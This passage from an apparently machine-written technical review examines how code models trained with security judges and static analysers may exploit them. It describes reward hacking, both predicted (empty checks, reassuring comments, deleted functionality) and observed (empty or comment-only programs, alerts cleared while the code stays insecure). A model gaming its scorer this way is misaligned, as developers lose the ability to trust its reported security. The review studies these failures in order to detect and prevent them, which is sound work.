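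Changing the tasks can also help. Wong and colleagues found less cheating when the training problems included easier ones, presumably because honest work then received more reward. SecCoderX, by contrast, deliberately uses tasks on which the student is likely to make security mistakes. Adding some tasks that the student can already solve securely might make it less likely to take shortcuts, but part of the training would then be spent on code that needs no improvement.

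According to Gupta and Joshi, only seven of the studies they surveyed tested a defence against exploitable false accepts during training, each on one task or a few models. A developer therefore cannot assume that a defence that works for mathematics will also work for a security judge.

### Shortcuts in security training

When a judge scores code for security, the student's most likely shortcuts seem to be deleting functionality, adding checks that do nothing, and writing comments that make the code sound secure. All three are mostly predictions about how a student would respond to a security judge, although two have close parallels in other training. The closest thing to a direct observation is the gap between reported progress and held-out results in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, but that gap alone does not identify a shortcut.

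**Deleting functionality** is a predicted shortcut in security training, and SecCoderX has a length term because of it. A more accurate judge would not prevent it, because an empty program really has no vulnerabilities. The main student that Wu and colleagues trained kept nearly all of its functionality, so it probably did not delete much. More functionality was lost without the similarity term, which could have come from deletion or from code that broke in some other way. SafeCoder's much greater losses are not evidence of this shortcut, because SafeCoder has no judge to exploit. The mathematics students that ended up giving empty answers show that the shortcut is realistic.

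**Adding checks that do nothing** is also only a prediction. In `get_value`, the condition `len >= 0` looks defensive but leaves the index unchecked. If SRCode's teacher marked the condition's three tokens as secure, they would add 0.6 to the reward, three times the largest penalty for a vulnerable program. SecCoderX does not reward individual checks, but added lines do not lower its similarity score, and a program can be up to 50% longer than the student's original answer and still earn the full length reward.

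In the arithmetic experiments, common triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau rather than a collapse. Defensive-looking checks are also common in code, and programs with them are probably more secure on average than programs without them. A student that learned this shortcut would therefore probably stop improving before its code was secure, instead of writing much less secure code than it did at the start.

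Unless it was due to chance, the SRCode student's gain on CWEval suggests that at least some of what it learned was useful. To find out whether it also learned to add empty checks, someone could remove each added check from its programs and see whether any attack that had failed now succeeds.

**Writing reassuring comments** is also a prediction, but a less certain one, because the evidence on how comments affect verdicts on fixed code is mixed. In the runs with a language model monitor, Wong and colleagues found that cheating students wrote more explanatory text around their code, but comments within the code did not become more common. Those students were cheating on programming tests, not hiding vulnerabilities.

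This is the easiest of the three shortcuts to block, because comments and any text outside the code can be removed before judging. The judge would lose some accurate information about what the code is for, but the task description already supplies much of it.

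## Checking the teacher against tools, tests and people

Static analysers, security tests and human experts can score programs in place of a language model. A developer who still prefers a language model can use any of them to find out how often the model is wrong.

### Objections to static analysers

Wu and colleagues give three reasons for training a judge for SecCoderX instead of using an analyser. Analysers cover a fixed set of CWE types and languages, so they miss whatever their rules leave out. Some, including CodeQL, are slow, which matters because each training step produces thousands of programs. Many also need code that compiles, but a coding task often asks for a single function.

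Wu and colleagues found that the analysers were slower than the 8-billion-parameter judge on comparable hardware and had lower F1 scores on the labelled test sets. But a scorer that flags a lot of code, as this judge does, tends to get a higher F1. An analyser that raises few alarms would have a low F1 even if nearly all of them were right.

The objection that analysers are too slow is the easiest to answer. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained Python coding models using a reward that came partly from Amazon's analyser CodeGuru. CodeGuru was too slow at first, mainly because it takes a long time to start. They then packed many programs into each request, as if they were files in a single project, and CodeGuru could check thousands of them in under a minute. At 2,500 a minute, checking the 1.2 million programs in a SecCoderX run would take eight hours.

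The need to compile matters mostly for languages such as C and C++. For Python, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) ran the analyser Semgrep on unfinished programs each time the model finished a line.

The most serious problem is that analysers miss many vulnerabilities. They are good at spotting dangerous code that is present, such as a database query made by joining strings. But according to *SPLASH* (2026), a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Lunghi and colleagues used several benchmarks, including SecEvalPlus, which has 140 Python tasks with both functional and security tests. On SecEvalPlus, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. This is close to a worst case, because Lunghi and colleagues chose SecEvalPlus as a benchmark where analysers rarely raise alerts.

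Analysers also raise false alarms, and a model may break a program to get rid of one. Tasks in BaxBench, a benchmark of web server programs, require the server to accept connections from other machines so that the tests can reach it. A Semgrep rule flags this setting as a risk. When Lunghi and colleagues passed the alert to models, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. Attacks on these servers then failed because nothing could connect to them. A student model rewarded for satisfying this rule would probably learn to do the same.

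### Students trained with analysers

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, wrote their own analyser for a training method called ReaL. It covers 18 CWE types and traces whether data from a user can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without a safeguard on the way. The reward is

r = α × r_quality + (1 − α) × r_function

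where r_quality is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise, r_function is the share of functional tests the program passes, and α sets the balance. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

The functional part of the reward is necessary. In ReaL's early experiments with r_quality alone, where an analyser scored the code, the student learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. SecCoderX has a length term to prevent the same shortcut when a language model is the judge.

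The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on two test sets, SecCodePLT+ (164 tasks on various weaknesses) and SafeSQL (85 database tasks). It gives the percentages of programs that pass every functional test, that the analyser finds secure, and that meet both conditions.

| Reward | SecCodePLT+: works | Secure | Both | SafeSQL: works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
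| No training | 29.9 | 39.0 | 11.0 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| Functional tests only | 78.0 | 34.8 | 28.7 | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Analyser only | 34.1 | 83.5 | 28.7 | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 |
| Both | 75.6 | 82.9 | 61.6 | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 |

Training on functional tests alone reduced the share of secure programs on the database tasks from 88.2% to 5.9%. The share also fell steeply for students with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. These drops are evidence that rewarding a model only for working code can make its code less secure. They are much stronger evidence than the HTTP programs in *When Talk Isn't Code*, where no training took place.

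The gains from the combined reward are far larger than those of SRCode or SecCoderX, but the results are not comparable because the same analyser supplied the reward and classified the test programs as secure or insecure. If the student learned to write flawed code that the analyser misses, that code would count as secure.

Another of Yao and colleagues' comparisons has the same problem. When they trained students with security tests instead of the analyser, the 7-billion-parameter student wrote programs that were both working and secure on 31.7% of the SecCodePLT+ tasks, compared with 61.6% for ReaL. They conclude that the analyser makes a better reward, but the analyser also scored the results, which gave the student trained on it an advantage.

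PurpCode's reward combines three checks. CodeGuru checks whether code is secure, tests check whether answers to ordinary coding problems work, and a language model judges whether a reply would help someone carry out an attack. Here too, the student learned to avoid writing code, because a reply without code always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the full reward of 1 only to replies that contained secure code. They gave refusals 0.8 because the model needs to turn down malicious requests.

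With a reward of 0.8 for refusing, a student still gets more reward on average by refusing any kind of task on which CodeGuru passes fewer than 80% of the student's programs. The trained models did not become evasive, though. On 589 harmless requests, the share that the 14-billion-parameter model answered with secure code rose from 84.7% to 97.3% during reinforcement learning. The training also included ordinary coding problems and security questions, which probably helped because refusing them earned no reward.

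For the same model, reinforcement learning raised the share of secure code from 54.7% to 98.4% on CodeLMSec and from 68.2% to 76.6% on CyberSecEval. On CWEval's Python tasks, which require code that both works and is secure, the model scored 52.0% (13 of 25 tasks) before and after training. The large gains appeared where an analyser alone did the scoring. Twenty-five tasks are too few to rule out a modest improvement on CWEval, but one as large as that on CodeLMSec would have been obvious.

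### A score that never varies

Sijwali and Saha set the reward in SecureCodeRL to 0.6 × R_func + 0.4 × R_sec, and used Bandit to compute R_sec. R_func gives partial credit: 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program runs without an error, 0.6 if it prints anything, and up to 1 for passing tests. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on programming competition problems and evaluated each version on 20 prompts. The best version wrote valid Python for 12 of them and passed at least one test on one problem.

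Bandit flagged none of the programs in the evaluation, so the security term added 0.4 to every reward. If the same happens in training, the student gets the same update as it would without the term. GRPO removes the 0.4 by subtracting the group's average reward. In PPO, which SecureCodeRL uses, the value network learns to predict the 0.4, so it cancels out of the advantage.

The choice of tasks partly explains this, since a program that reads some numbers and prints an answer has little room for security flaws. Broken code may also have contributed, because analysers report nothing on programs they can't parse. Lunghi and colleagues discarded such programs in one of their experiments for this reason. Depending on the version of Sijwali and Saha's model, between 40% and 85% of its programs were not valid Python, and all of these invalid programs counted as secure.

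An analyser that flags few insecure programs can leave most groups without a signal. Suppose it flags 5.6% of them, as on SecEvalPlus, and the student writes eight insecure programs for one task. If the flags are independent, the chance that it flags none of the eight is 0.944⁸, or 63%. The real chance is probably higher, because programs for the same task tend to have the same flaw.

PurpCode's training software leaves out groups in which every reward is the same. To keep the number of useful groups steady, it divides the target number by the share that was useful in the previous batch. If the target is 64 and half of the last batch was useful, it samples 128 prompts. This makes training more efficient but also means the student never trains on tasks where the analyser misses every flaw.

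### Before training: measuring the judge's errors

Whatever the scorer, a developer can estimate its error rates before training starts. With pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, the false accept rate comes from the vulnerable versions and the false reject rate from the fixed ones. The number of programs needed for each is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a false accept rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025 ≈ 246 insecure programs. Measuring a false reject rate of 59%, the SecCoderX judge's average, to the same precision takes another 372 secure ones.

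The developer needs these rates for each type of weakness, because an average can hide types that the teacher tends to miss. Measuring them for SecCoderX's 24 CWE categories would take about 5,900 insecure programs.

Existing test sets vary widely in how many vulnerable examples they have per category. PrimeVul's paired test set has 435 vulnerable functions in 62 categories, or about seven per category, which gives each category's estimate a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. ProSec has only 12 categories. If half of its samples are vulnerable, it has an average of about 280 vulnerable programs per category, which would be enough for separate estimates. Wu and colleagues tested their judge on both sets but report only overall figures for each set.

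The formula assumes that the programs are independent, but answers to the same task are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers in which errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. With that much correlation, about 1,160 programs, eight for each task, would provide as much information as 246 independent ones, so taking one program from each task requires far fewer programs.

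The developer should also change the comments and names in the test programs without changing what the code does, then run the judge again. Rerunning the judge on the unchanged programs is also worthwhile, because some verdicts will differ even when nothing has changed.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend deliberately trying to fool the judge. In one study they review, replies consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false accept rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Those tasks were not about security, so a security judge needs different probes, such as a vulnerable program that contains a reassuring comment or a check that does nothing.

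### During training: a second scorer

The error rates can change once training starts, because the student's programs change. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The models were not being trained, so this is only indirect evidence of what happens as a student improves.

A developer can periodically run a second scorer on a sample of the student's new programs, without adding its score to the reward. If the judge's score keeps rising while the second scorer's stalls or falls, the student is probably exploiting the judge, and the developer can return to an earlier version of the student.

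The second scorer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the judge. Another language model may make many of the same ones. A misleading comment is less likely to affect a static analyser, but analysers and language models both often miss absent checks. If the judge and an analyser both accept a version of `get_value` with no check for negative numbers, their agreement is weak evidence that the code is safe. A test that requests element −1 would show whether the code handles a negative index safely.

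Tests take a lot of work to write, but the same ones can be reused at every stage of training. A few hundred tasks with tests would be enough to track a student through a whole run, even if training uses 24,000 tasks. The developer would need a separate set for the final evaluation, because choosing the best version of the student by its score on one set inflates that score.

### After training: an independent measurement

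Lunghi and colleagues give the clearest example of how misleading it can be to measure a model's progress with the tool that guided it. They passed analyser alerts to models writing code for 73 Python tasks. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons between guided and unguided models. According to an independent judge validated against human annotations, security improved significantly in only two. In some cases, the model's changes cleared the alert but left the program insecure. These models had no training on the alerts. A student trained for thousands of updates to satisfy an analyser would have far more opportunity to learn such changes.

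Security and functionality also need to be measured on the same program. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) describes a model whose code for one task passed every functional test but contained a vulnerability. When a method for making its code more secure was applied, the model wrote a useless program that passed every security test. Averaging security and functionality scores separately over many tasks can hide such trade-offs.

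Of the three benchmarks in SRCode's evaluation, only CWEval measures both whether code works and whether it is secure. CodeLMSec checks security with CodeQL, and CyberSecEval's code-writing tasks count a program as secure if it matches nothing on a list of insecure patterns.

Accounts of CWEval differ slightly. According to Liu and colleagues, it also uses CodeQL, while Quan and colleagues mention only running the code.

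Researchers also change the benchmarks, so scores reported under the same benchmark name are not always comparable. Liu and colleagues replaced CyberSecEval's pattern matching with CodeGuru, which they considered more accurate, but CodeGuru had also supplied the student's rewards. Quan and colleagues added 181 CodeQL queries to CodeLMSec because the original ones covered few types of weakness. The added queries may partly explain why they measured 89.2% for PurpCode's 14-billion-parameter model, while Liu and colleagues reported 98.4%.

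### What analysers, tests and people miss

Every reference for checking a judge has errors. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes CodeQL's results as a proxy for security, because CodeQL can flag risky-looking code that is safe and miss flaws that depend on particular values or runtime behaviour. The same study repeats its evaluation on a benchmark that combines CodeQL with a second analyser, SonarQube, which helps rule out errors specific to one tool but not weaknesses that both miss. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* gives an example of a vulnerable program in which CodeQL found nothing, even with GitHub's extended rules for the relevant CWE.

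It is also unclear how many of the flaws analysers find would matter to an attacker. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that only 11.8% were claimed to have detected at least one exploitable vulnerability. Nearly all the analysers were evaluated on custom benchmarks, which makes their accuracy hard to compare.

Security tests give more direct evidence, but they cover only the attacks their writers thought of. Even functional tests, which are easier to write, are often incomplete. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval lowered models' success rates by up to 19% to 29%. For MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of one model's programs that a fuller set rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the fuller set had also rejected correct programs.

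Having a language model write the tests would save money, but those tests would also need checking. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair faulty test suites were defective and rejected the correct solution. Those tests checked functionality, and good security tests are probably harder to write.

Human experts can consider attacks that no test covers, but their time is expensive. If a review takes ten minutes, two experts who each review all 246 programs would need 82 hours in total. They may also disagree, especially about a function that is safe only if its callers check the inputs. It would help to agree on a standard beforehand, such as requiring every function to check its own inputs. The experts should then work separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and report how often they agreed.

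Mistakes in the reference also distort the measured error rates. Suppose the experts mislabel a random 10% of a sample that is half secure and half insecure. The measured J is the true J multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.10, so a judge with a J of 0.25 appears to have a J of 0.20. If the reference makes the same mistakes as the judge, the measured J can be too high instead. An inflated J is more dangerous for a developer deciding whether to trust the judge, and this risk is the main reason not to check one language model only with another.

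### How SRCode and SecCoderX compare with these standards

Gupta and Joshi's survey lists what studies of imperfect scorers should report. The table applies the most relevant items and the checks described above to the two main systems.

| What to report | SRCode | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's identity and prompt | Yes | Yes, and the judge is public |
| Error rates on labelled code | No | Yes, on four test sets |
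| Error rates on the student's own programs | No | No |
| Verdicts after changes to comments or names | No | No |
| An independent score during training | No | No |
| Variation between repeated training runs | No | No |
| Students from more than one model family | Yes | Yes |
| A run without the judge's score | Yes | Yes |
| Results for each type of weakness | No, only by severity | No |
| Security and functionality tested together after training | Yes, on CWEval | Yes, on CWEval |

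SRCode's main weakness is that nobody audited the teacher. The evaluation after training is better, because CWEval runs the code and was not used in the reward. CodeLMSec is less independent, because it scores the student's programs with CodeQL, which also screened the repairs that the student learned from. Part of the gain could therefore come from learning what CodeQL accepts.

SecCoderX has much better evidence about its judge, but all of it comes from existing datasets. Neither the paper nor its appendices include a test of the judge on the student's programs.

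Another weak point is the functionality score on CyberSecEval, which depends on Gemini-2.5-Flash's grades. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of the grades by hand and report that the "vast majority" were correct, but give no number. If 45 of the 50 were correct, Gemini's true accuracy could be from about 79% to 96%.

They also defend the grades by arguing that Gemini ranks the models much as CWEval's tests do. This is true for CodeLlama and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, but not for the main student. After training, the main student's functionality score rose from 54.3% to 56.5% when graded by Gemini but fell from 60.2% to 56.1% on CWEval's tests, although the changes are small and the tasks are different.

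Gemini also graded its own programs and gave them an average of 95.1%, the highest score of any model. On CWEval's tests, its programs scored only 35.3% for functionality, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1's. This is a good reason to have a different model do the grading, though it is not clear evidence of favouritism, because a formatting problem could explain the low test score.

The missing test of SecCoderX's judge would now be fairly easy to run, because the judge and the trained students are public and CWEval already has the tests. On those tests, the main student wrote 79 insecure programs before training and 73 after. Running the judge on all 152 would give its false accept rate on the student's own code to within about 6 percentage points, if the rate is near 20%. Comparing the rates before and after training would also give some indication of whether the student had learned to write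 insecure code that the judge accepts, but with so few programs, only a difference of about 13 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.
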